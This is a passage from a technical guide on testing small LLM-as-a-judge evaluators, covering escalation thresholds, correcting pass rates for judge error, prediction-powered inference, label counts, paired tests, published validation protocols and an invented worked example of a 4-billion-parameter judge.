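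Most of the labels are also preferences, so if people overrate long responses, a multicalibrated judge will learn the same bias. The method corrects average errors within groups, so it doesn't show whether adding a citation to a response would change the verdict. For a project with a few hundred labels, it is more realistic to calculate the calibration error separately for a few important groups, such as pairs in which the judge picked the longer response.

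### Setting a threshold and checking it in use

1. Collect at least 100 labelled items from the judge's real workload, and run both the first judge and the stronger one on them. Treat each workload separately. Subramanian set a threshold for Jev on 78 development items from RewardBench 2 that happened to be easy. The threshold then escalated nothing on the test items, and accuracy was 8.5 points below that of Opus.

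2. Fix the judge's setup first, including the type of output. When Li and colleagues put the same question to Jev as a choice between two labels and as a yes/no statement, the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average.

3. Try a range of thresholds. For each item, record d = −1 if the combination is wrong and the stronger judge alone is right, +1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that satisfies

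   average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

   where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of items. This tolerates a loss of two points and allows for sampling error. Suppose a threshold loses two items in 100 and gains none. The average is exactly −0.02, but the lower bound is −0.043, so the threshold fails. In simulations, looking only at the average led to losses above two points 40% to 50% of the time. The lower bound reduced this to about 5%, and to under 1% with a separate threshold for each benchmark.

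4. Be careful when no item changes. Then s is zero and the formula reports no uncertainty at all, although a true loss of almost 3% would still produce no losses in 100 items about 5% of the time. Ruling out a 2% loss takes about 150 items without one. If no threshold passes, escalate everything.

5. Test the chosen threshold once on new labelled items. In a live test on 570 new pairs, Li and colleagues matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but only by escalating 74% of the pairs, which saved a quarter of the fee. If the saving is that small, it may be simpler to use the stronger judge for everything.

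6. After deployment, track the share of items escalated. A sudden change suggests that the inputs or the judge have changed, though a stable share doesn't prove that the verdicts are still good.

7. Send a random sample of the accepted verdicts to a person as well. Escalated items can't reveal what the first judge gets wrong when it is confident. With 200 sampled verdicts, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% would show up as about 20 errors instead of 10. Choose a new threshold if that happens, and whenever the judge, the prompt or the model under test changes.

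## How the judge's errors change the result, and how many labels are needed

A developer who grades a system's replies with a judge usually reports the share that the judge calls right. This apparent pass rate differs from the true one, because the judge rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones:

apparent rate = true rate × acceptance rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 99% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones. It grades system A, which is truly right 70% of the time, and system B, which is right 80% of the time:

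A: 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 81.3%

B: 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 87.2%

B still comes out ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 5.9. Subtracting one line from the other shows why:

apparent gap = true gap × (acceptance rate + detection rate − 1)

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 0.59 for this judge, 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random.

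*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw scores are too high when the true rate is below (1 − detection) / (2 − acceptance − detection), and too low when it is above. This threshold is 97.6% for the judge above, so its raw scores are too high for almost every system. For a judge with 90% acceptance and 70% detection, the threshold is 75%.

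If the tester knows the error rates, solving the first formula for the true rate undoes the damage:

true rate = (apparent rate + detection rate − 1) / J

For A this gives (0.813 − 0.40) / 0.59 = 70%, and for B (0.872 − 0.40) / 0.59 = 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

### When the judge makes different errors on different systems

Suppose system C is right 75% of the time, but its wrong answers are so fluent that the judge catches only 30% of them. Its apparent rate is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 91.75%, which puts it 4.6 points ahead of B. Correcting it with the 60% detection rate measured on the other systems gives (0.9175 − 0.40) / 0.59 = 87.7%, which widens C's false lead to 7.7 points. To recover C's true rate, we need C's own detection rate, which gives (0.9175 − 0.70) / 0.29 = 75%.

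*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case that is worse than this invented one. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A large judge, Mistral Large, then judged whether each model's reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the final answer letter.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
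| Acceptance rate | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Detection rate | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Apparent accuracy | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen, but it appeared 12.7 points worse by the judge's scores and 33 points worse after the shared correction. The main cause was that the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's right answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning and the labels record only the letter.

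Qwen's corrected score is also 14 points too low, even though it uses Qwen's own error rates. At Qwen's true accuracy, those rates predict an apparent accuracy of 88.0%, but the judge gave 82.6%. The formula divides this 5.4-point difference by J, which is only 0.38, and so produces the 14-point error. Any small error in the inputs grows in the same way when J is low.

A tester therefore has to measure acceptance and detection for each system being graded. Checking that the systems' J values don't differ significantly is not enough. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the J values didn't differ significantly and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

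### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

If people must label some of each system's answers anyway, the tester could report the share they mark as correct. The judge is worth using only if it makes that estimate more precise.

Prediction-powered inference does this by starting from the human labels and using the judge to correct for luck in which answers people happened to label:

estimate = share right among labelled answers + λ × (judge's approval rate on the other answers − its approval rate on the labelled ones)

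Suppose people label 200 of system A's answers and call 138 of them (69.0%) right. The judge approves 79.0% of those 200 and 81.3% of another 1,000. The labelled answers seem slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate of A's accuracy should go up. With λ = 0.68, it becomes 69.0 + 0.68 × 2.3 = 70.6%.

The weight λ is the covariance between verdicts and labels, divided by the product of the verdicts' variance and (1 + labelled / unlabelled). If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels, λ is about zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. A poor judge therefore does much less harm here than in the inverted formula.

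The table compares the options for system A, with 1,200 graded answers and 200 human labels.

| Method | Expected result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 81.3% | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Inverted formula | 70% | ±7.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±4.9 points |
| Labels drawn in proportion from approved and rejected answers | 70% | ±4.9 points |

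Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin and the only wrong result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found the same problem with real machine translations, where 95% intervals from one model-based judge contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time.

The inverted formula gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone, because a random sample of 200 answers contains only about 60 wrong ones, too few to pin down the detection rate. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited judge verdicts and equal acceptance and detection rates, both rates must exceed 85.4% for the formula to beat human labels alone. Even then, it helps only for systems with accuracy near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *Efficient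 Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the inverted formula for right/wrong verdicts.

The last row needs no special statistics. If the judge approved 81% of the answers, the tester picks 81% of the answers for people to label from the approved ones and the rest from the rejected ones. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample of human labels, grouped by the judge's scores, and adding corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more labels for the kinds of items on which the judge predicts people's labels poorly.

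The inverted formula is still useful in one case, when the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the system's real output. For example, a test set might be built so that half its answers are wrong. The formula stays unbiased with such a set if the judge's error rates are the same there as on the real output. Plain prediction-powered inference would be biased, because it needs a random sample of the system's own answers.

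Neither method can correct for an unrepresentative sample of labels when the judge is weak. On Fiedler's biology questions, prediction-powered inference estimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. The published error rates imply that 193 of Gemma's 239 labelled answers were right, compared with 163 of Qwen's, a gap of 12.6 points. The labelled sample therefore exaggerated Gemma's lead, and the judge was too inaccurate to reveal this.

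*SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses small judges only to rank systems. A compressed Llama 3.1 model scores each response in a pair from 1 to 10. The method fits a weight for each system to a small set of human preferences, then multiplies the judge's scores for that system by the weight. If the judge gives two responses 8 and 7 but their systems have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the products are 3.2 and 4.2, so the second response wins.

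On two writing tasks from a to-do list application, the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.48 and 0.57 with people's rankings, while several methods based on GPT-4 had negative correlations on one of the tasks. But the weights already reflect people's opinions of the systems, so these results should be compared with a ranking made from the 360 human votes per task without a judge. The weights also can't help choose between two responses from the same system, since both get the same weight.

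### How many labels a judge can save

The saving from prediction-powered inference depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

equivalent labels = actual labels / (1 − r² × share of answers without a label)

In the example, r² is 0.48 and five sixths of the answers have no label, so 200 labels do the work of 334. With unlimited verdicts, the multiplier depends only on r:

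| Correlation with people | r² | Each label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.1 labels |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 labels |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 labels |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 labels |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The local judges in Tiwari's study would fall below 0.2, since their correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 give r² values of about 0.08 and 0.12. If those correlations held for the system being graded, each label would be worth 1.08 or 1.13 labels used without the judge. Under the same condition, Qwen2.5-7B's correlation of 0.484 with the SummEval experts would make each label worth about 1.3.

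*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge giving right/wrong verdicts is no better at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Small judges are usually no better than the models they grade. In the paper's experiments, larger reductions appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

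For comparing two systems, the relevant figure is the correlation between how much better people rate one system's answer to a question and how much better the judge rates it. Gao and colleagues show that the share of labels saved is roughly the square of this correlation. A judge can score well on the ordinary correlation between its ratings and people's by recognizing easy questions, but that does little to show which system is better.

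Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the full width of the confidence interval below 10 points, but the example is an extreme case. The judge has 90% acceptance, 70% detection and an apparent rate of 30%, which corresponds to a system that is truly right about 0% of the time. At an apparent rate of 70%, the same judge would need about 540 labels, split equally between right and wrong answers.

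### Scoring, ranking and picking

How much these errors matter depends on what the developer does with the verdicts.

| Use | What the tester should measure |
|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting one response | How often approved responses are right and rejected ones wrong |
| Ranking systems | Acceptance and detection rates for each system |
| Picking the best of several responses | How much better the judge's picks are than random ones, prompt by prompt |

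When a verdict decides what happens to a single response, errors cannot average out. For system A, 85% of the answers that the example judge approves are right and 96% of those it rejects are wrong, so its rejections are much safer to act on than its approvals. For a system that is right only 30% of the time, about half of the answers the same judge approves would be right.

A judge can make large errors and still rank systems correctly if its errors are similar for every system. In *Judging the Judges* (a 2025 paper, unrelated to the 2026 one of the same name), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested thirteen judges on answers from nine models. Only the best and largest judges came reasonably close to people's scores, and even they were up to 5 points off. Smaller judges and a simple text-matching rule still gave a reasonable signal for ranking the nine models. The nine included both base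 models and models tuned to follow instructions, which probably differ enough in quality to be easy to rank.

A judge that is weaker than every system it grades can even reverse their ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for two-option questions that every system gets right whenever the judge does. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly. System X gets those 80 and 5 others right, for a true accuracy of 85%, while system Y gets those 80 and 15 others right, for 95%. The judge marks an answer right if it matches its own, so it also gives credit for mistakes it shares with a system. It shares 15 with X and only 5 with Y, and therefore scores X at 95% and Y at 85%.

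To pick the best of several responses, a judge must tell apart responses to the same prompt, and its overall correlation with reference scores can overstate how well it does this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores came from the prompts, so the overall correlation partly reflected the judge's ability to tell which prompts had drawn good responses, which doesn't help it choose between four responses to one prompt.

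Landesberg measures usefulness by recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best responses − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it found the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Ties were part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on a set of 7,000 pairs. The higher figure is probably optimistic, because the set included 500 easy pairs with one deliberately unhelpful response, and the gains were less consistent with four responses. Landesberg accepts the reference scores from an earlier project as given, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in those scores.

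### Margins of error

For a share p measured on n independent items, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a judge agrees with 85% of 200 labels, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 5 percentage points either way. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%.

| Labels | Margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 points |
| 100 | ±7.0 points |
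| 200 | ±4.9 points |
| 500 | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. Detection rates are less certain than accuracy because only the wrong answers count towards them. If 60 of 200 labelled answers are wrong and the judge catches 60% of them, the margin of error on the detection rate is 12 points either way, or 48% to 72%. Across that range, an apparent rate of 81.3% gives a corrected rate between 62% and 75%.

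The simple formula fails for small samples and extreme results. If a judge is right on 20 items out of 20, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for shares measured on fewer than 100 items, runs from 84% to 100% in this case. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to correct for judge errors, but 15 is far too few for a useful estimate.

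### Paired tests

Two systems being compared should answer the same questions, because a hard question then lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Gao and colleagues found that using separate inputs for each system raised the variance of the human-only comparison by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

Suppose people label two systems' answers to the same 200 questions. One system gets 150 right and the other 164, a gap of 7 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a margin of error of 8 points, so the gap could be chance. McNemar's test, which is paired, uses only the questions that exactly one system got right. Suppose there are 34 of these, 24 won by the better system and 10 by the weaker one. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the 34, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.4%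 of the time, so the difference is statistically significant. The test works equally well for comparing two judges against the same labels.

Running such a test on the judge's raw verdicts can show a difference between two equally accurate systems. Suppose both are right 75% of the time, but the judge catches 60% of one's errors and 50% of the other's. Their apparent accuracy rates would be 84.3% and 86.8%. With 10,000 verdicts on each system, that difference would be about five standard errors from zero, and adding more verdicts would make the false finding look even more certain.

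This risk remains even when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when the agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one system stands out. The test should either use the human labels or be corrected by prediction-powered inference. Arawjo provides corrected versions of nine common tests.

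### Many comparisons

Comparing every pair of eight prompts takes 28 tests, so some differences may look significant by chance, as with pairs of languages. Holm's correction reduces this risk. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

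With four p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results are significant because they fall below their limits. The third is above its limit, although 0.03 would have been significant on its own. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used this correction for its 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions of its judges.

When people rank systems by vote, earlier votes sometimes decide which pair they compare next. The labels are then not a fixed random sample, so most versions of prediction-powered inference don't apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version that does.

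### Several verdicts on one question

All the margins above assume independent items. Four responses to one question aren't independent, since a judge that misunderstands the question may misjudge all four. If each question has m verdicts and their errors correlate at ρ, then

effective number of verdicts = total verdicts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a judge is tested on 50 questions with four responses each, and its errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 verdicts carry as much information as 200 / 2.5 = 80 independent ones. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error is then 7.8 points instead of 4.9. Rerunning the judge on the same items adds even less information. Repeated votes by Qwen3 judges had an error correlation of about 0.95. At that level, five votes on each of 200 items would produce 1,000 verdicts with as much information as about 208 independent ones.

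The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. The tester draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all of each question's verdicts, and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When comparing two systems, the tester must keep both systems' answers to a question together.

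In Zhu's checklist test, the judge's error rate was 4.72% over 1,800 usable verdicts. Treating those verdicts as independent would give an interval of about 3.7% to 5.7%. But they came from only 13 questions, and five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Resampling by question gave an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%, about twice as wide. Even that may be too narrow, because Arawjo found that most resampled intervals are overconfident below 100 items, and this test had only 13 questions. Labelling one answer to each of many questions gives a more precise error rate than labelling many answers to a few questions.

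## Published validation protocols and a complete test of one small judge

Three published protocols each combine several of the tests described so far, but all of them leave out something needed to test a small judge.

### Three protocols and what they cover

Norman and colleagues end their study with a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, to be followed before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa beside percent agreement, and treat kappa as the main figure.
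2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 with caching off, and report its test-retest reliability.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This protocol takes little work because the benchmarks supply the labels. On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, three runs in both orders take 3 × 2 × (2,391 + 350) = 16,446 calls, or about three hours for a local judge that needs 0.7 seconds per call. But steps 2 and 5 require pairs, so they don't apply to a pointwise judge. Public benchmarks also can't show how well a judge will do on a company's own material.

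*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* proposes an "audit trail", a list of things to report. The list includes the number of valid and readable items, the treatment of ties, the parser's success rate and its rule for failures, the effects of swapping and padding, the error correlation within a jury, and every raw reply and intermediate verdict in a debate. It also includes paired tests, a correction for multiple comparisons, and intervals. The parser entries matter most for small judges, which are more likely to produce unreadable replies. The audit trail sets no limits, so a judge can't pass or fail it.

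The third protocol is a piece of free software. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a tool from the research institute RAND that takes labelled items and has a language model write altered versions of them. A second model checks the alterations, a person can accept, edit or reject them, and then the judge grades the results. The tool can

- change only the layout, with blank lines, extra spaces or indentation
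- paraphrase a response, lengthen it or shorten it
- rewrite a response so that the correct verdict reverses
- write new responses for each level of a scoring scale
- edit the record of an AI agent's actions so that it breaks or follows the rules
- send the same item several times.

Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges, none of them small. Llama 4 Maverick is listed at 17 billion parameters, but that counts only the parameters it uses for each token. No judge did well on every test, and the paper concludes that layout changes reduce reliability more than wording changes. The table shows the average rate at which the four judges gave the expected score.

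| Version of the response | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | HarmBench, harmful or not | FORTRESS, security misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, sent repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed (average of three tests) | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

These figures don't support the conclusion about layout. The paper defines its metric as a match with the expected score, so a judge that gives the same wrong score before and after a layout change fails the layout test. If the repeats use that metric too, the judges did slightly worse on unchanged essays than on reformatted ones. Compared with the unchanged versions, layout changes lowered the match rate by 13 points on HarmBench and 5 on FORTRESS, while paraphrasing lowered it by 26 on FORTRESS and did not lower it elsewhere. Most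 tests used only about ten items. A judge that gets five out of ten right has a 95% interval of 24% to 76%, so many of these differences could be noise. Users of the harness would get a more reliable test by adding items and counting how many verdicts differ from the verdict on the original response.

The harness is the only one of the three that tests whether a verdict changes when it should. In records of agents' actions, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 planted violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records edited to follow the rules. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with planted violations, mostly because the safety training of the model that wrote them interfered, so the human review step is essential for harmful material.

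| What a small judge needs | Minimum Viable Validation Protocol | Audit trail | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Yes, on public benchmarks | Measured in the study, but not on the list | Only through the labels supplied |
| Repetition | Yes, at least three runs | Only for juries | Yes |
| Order of responses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other irrelevant cues | No | Padding | Layout, wording and length |
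| Sensitivity to real changes in quality | No | No | Yes |
| Groups and languages | No | No | No |
| Confidence | No | No | No |
| Parser failures | No | Yes | No |
| Sample size | No minimum number of items | Item counts and intervals | User's choice; about ten per test in the study |

*BabelJudge* (2026) fills part of the language gap. It applies five kinds of edit, each at two strengths, to ten responses per language and tests each result in two orders, which takes 200 judge calls per language. The study ran a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge on an ordinary Apple computer. Ten original responses per language are too few to compare languages, but the design is easy to enlarge.

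### Where the thresholds come from

The numbers 0.95 and 0.10 in step 5 first appear in a hypothesis that Norman and colleagues wrote down on 14 April 2026. They predicted that at least one judge would have test-retest reliability above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. By then they had already measured the two judges that fit this description, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they acknowledge basing their hypotheses on earlier phases of the study. The paper cites no outside source for either number and gives no evidence that a bias of 0.09 is harmless.

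The 0.95 threshold only triggers the check on position bias and is not a pass mark, so a judge with a reliability of 0.93 and a bias of 0.15 never reaches step 5.

Qwen 3 8B might pass the 0.10 bias limit, even though it inspired that limit. Its published bias of 0.192 is probably double the figure a tester would get by following step 2 as written, because its flip rate limits that figure to about 0.095. GPT-4o-mini passes under either calculation, with a reliability of 0.959 and a bias of 0.047 on MT-Bench, although it changes 38% of its JudgeBench verdicts when the responses swap places. Both judges would fail a limit on the flip rate measured on hard pairs.

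Other thresholds have similar problems. Han and colleagues require a correlation of at least 0.80 because statisticians conventionally call that "very strong", a label unrelated to the judge's purpose. *BabelJudge* combines several measures into one score and shows scores of 0.70 or more in green. Its judge scored 0.700 in English, although it picked the same response in both orders only 63% of the time.

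When bad items are rare, a judge can agree with humans on most items and still miss most of the bad ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing grammar. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, compared with 47% for a single person.

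Netflix sets its limit relative to people. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe judges that check short texts explaining why a viewer might like a show. At least three people rate each item in a weekly sample. On every measure, the judge must score no lower than

average of the individual raters − 2 × their standard deviation

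This allows for hard samples. If three raters catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad texts, the judge has to catch 80%. If they catch 95%, 80% and 65%, it has to catch only 50%. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but a safety check shouldn't become more lenient because people find the dangerous cases hard to recognize. The standard deviation is also very rough with only three raters.

A single threshold can't suit both a training-data filter and a safety check, because the same mistake has a different cost in each. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and compare two judges:

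| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 80% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 95% |
| Agreement with people | 94.2% | 81.5% |
| Wrong answers let through | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 | 180 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 58 | 185 |
| Total cost if letting a wrong answer through costs 20 | 818 | 280 |

A 90% agreement threshold would select the lenient judge for both jobs. The strict judge is the better choice when a missed error is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a rejected right answer. Netflix similarly gives the detection rate three times the weight of the acceptance rate when it tunes its judges.

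*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends setting a threshold for the specific field before the test. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes a higher threshold for high-risk cases and applies it to the lower end of the 95% interval, so that a lucky result on a small sample isn't enough to pass. The example below follows both rules.

### An invented judge, tested from start to finish

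Judge S and all its results are invented. It is a chat model with 4 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, that runs on a software company's own computer. It receives a customer's question, the relevant help article and a chatbot's answer, and replies "correct" or "incorrect". Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that word.

The company has two uses in mind. It wants to filter 50,000 old answers to train its next chatbot, and to check live answers before customers see them. It sets the limits first:

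- **Filter:** at most 7% of the answers it keeps may be wrong, and it may lose at most 5% of the right ones.
- **Live check:** it must catch at least 95% of wrong answers, and the lower end of the 95% interval has to meet that figure.

The test then goes as follows.

1. The company tries five prompts on 100 old answers and picks the best. It then freezes the prompt, the model file, the settings and the parser.
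2. It draws 500 other answers at random, each to a different question. Two people label each answer separately and a third settles disagreements, which is also the labelling plan in *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes a 600-item check of its judge. The labellers mark 450 answers right and 50 wrong, and note what is wrong with each of the 50.
3. Editors take 100 of the right answers and change one fact in each, such as a price or a menu name. Two people confirm that the results are wrong.
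4. Judge S grades these 100 wrong answers and their 100 originals three times each. It also grades them with a new layout, with polite padding, with the added sentence "Our billing team has confirmed this", and under three rewordings of the prompt.
5. Translators put 200 right answers and the 100 wrong ones into Spanish, the customers' other main language.

The early results look excellent. Judge S accepts 98% of the right answers and catches 91 of the 100 answers with a changed fact. Its grades match people's on 93.6% of the random sample and almost never change when it grades the same answer again. A company that ran only these tests would probably use Judge S for both jobs.

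The 91% is misleading because the editors had built errors of a kind that Judge S was good at finding. According to the labellers' notes from step 2, only 22 of the 50 wrong answers in the random sample contain a false statement. The other 28 leave out a condition, for example that refunds end after 14 days. Judge S caught 20 of the 22 but only 7 of the 28. Everything in those 28 answers matches the help article, so a judge that looks for contradictions will find none.

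To measure the weakness properly, the editors remove a necessary condition from another 100 correct answers. Judge S catches the omission in 24. People working alone catch 89%, so the task isn't unreasonable.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, random sample | 468 of 500 (93.6%) | 91–95% |
| Agreement from always replying "correct" | 450 of 500 (90%) | – |
| Right answers accepted | 441 of 450 (98%) | 96–99% |
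| Wrong answers caught, random sample | 27 of 50 (54%) | 40–67% |
| Changed facts caught | 91 of 100 | 84–95% |
| Missing conditions caught | 24 of 100 | 17–33% |
| Verdicts that varied over three runs | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 0.1–2.8% |
| Verdicts changed by layout or padding, whichever is worse | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0.8–5.0% |
| Verdicts changed by the worst of three rewordings | 6 of 200 (3%) | 1.4–6.4% |
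| Changed facts caught when the answer claims staff approval | 77 of 100 | 68–84% |
| Right answers accepted in Spanish | 178 of 200 (89%) | 84–93% |
| Missed conditions approved with confidence of 0.9 or more | 61 of 76 (80%) | 70–88% |
| Unreadable replies | 0 of 500 | 0–0.8% |

**The filter passes for English answers only.** If 10% of the 50,000 old answers are wrong, Judge S keeps 44,100 right answers and 2,300 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 5%. Given the interval for the detection rate, the final share could be between 3.6% and 6.4%, which is below the limit of 7%. In Spanish, Judge S would throw away 11% of the right answers, so people or another judge should filter the Spanish answers. The company should also delete claims of staff approval before grading.

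Answers with false statements drop from 2,200 to 200, but answers with missing conditions drop only from 2,800 to 2,100. A chatbot trained on this data could learn to leave out conditions, so the company needs a second check for missing conditions.

Judge S fails the live check. Out of 1,000 answers a day, it would stop 54 of the 100 wrong ones and let 46 through. Sending low-confidence cases to a person wouldn't help enough, because Judge S gives high-confidence approval to most answers with missing conditions. To pass, a judge could miss at most 3 of 200 wrong answers, which gives an interval of 96% to 99% for the share it catches. Judge S could still work as an extra alarm, since three quarters of the answers it rejects are wrong, but its approval can't replace a human check.

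| Step | Judge calls | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trying five prompts on 100 answers | 500 | 200 |
| Random sample of 500 answers | 500 | 1,000 |
| 200 built errors | 200 | 400 |
| Settling 40 disagreements | – | 40 |
| Two more runs on 200 answers | 400 | – |
| Three irrelevant edits to 200 answers, with 60 edits checked by two people | 600 | 120 |
| Three rewordings of the prompt | 600 | – |
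| 300 Spanish translations, checked by one person each | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 3,100 | 2,060 |

Judge S needs about 36 minutes at 0.7 seconds per call, while people need about 69 hours at two minutes per label, so cutting the number of judge calls would save almost no time. A company that can collect only a few hundred labels should use them on the random sample and read every wrong answer in it.

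### When to test again

**Compressed weights.** Many people compress a small judge to fit it on their hardware, and check only that its accuracy stays the same. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found that this check can miss most of what changed. When they compressed a Qwen2.5-7B judge to 4 bits, its RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.07 points, but 6.4% of its verdicts changed. It got 94 pairs wrong that it had judged correctly before compression, and corrected its verdict on 96 others. The same method changed 37.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts.

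For reward models, they treat compression as random noise in the difference between two responses' scores. If that difference is m and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then

probability of a changed verdict = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 16% when the scores differ by one σ and about 2% when they differ by two. Small models change more verdicts because more of their decisions are this close. The formula overestimated the overall rate in all 30 settings that used reward models, but it can fail badly for chat models used as judges. Shewale and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the changes directly on 200 to 500 problems. A changed verdict isn't necessarily harmful, so the tester should count the gains and losses in each category of item. If Judge S had been tested before compression, its scorecard would describe a different judge.

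**A new model version.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters as judges of research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't occur when the same model graded code.

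They suggest a quick check of about 200 calls on a fixed set of items from the judge's own field, with three questions in this order:

1. Do more than half of the items get the same score, or do clearly good and clearly flawed items score almost alike? If so, don't use the new version.
2. Do the two versions rank the items less consistently than either version does when rerun? If so, score everything again or keep the old version.
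3. Do more than 10% of the items cross the pass mark? If so, adjust the scores.

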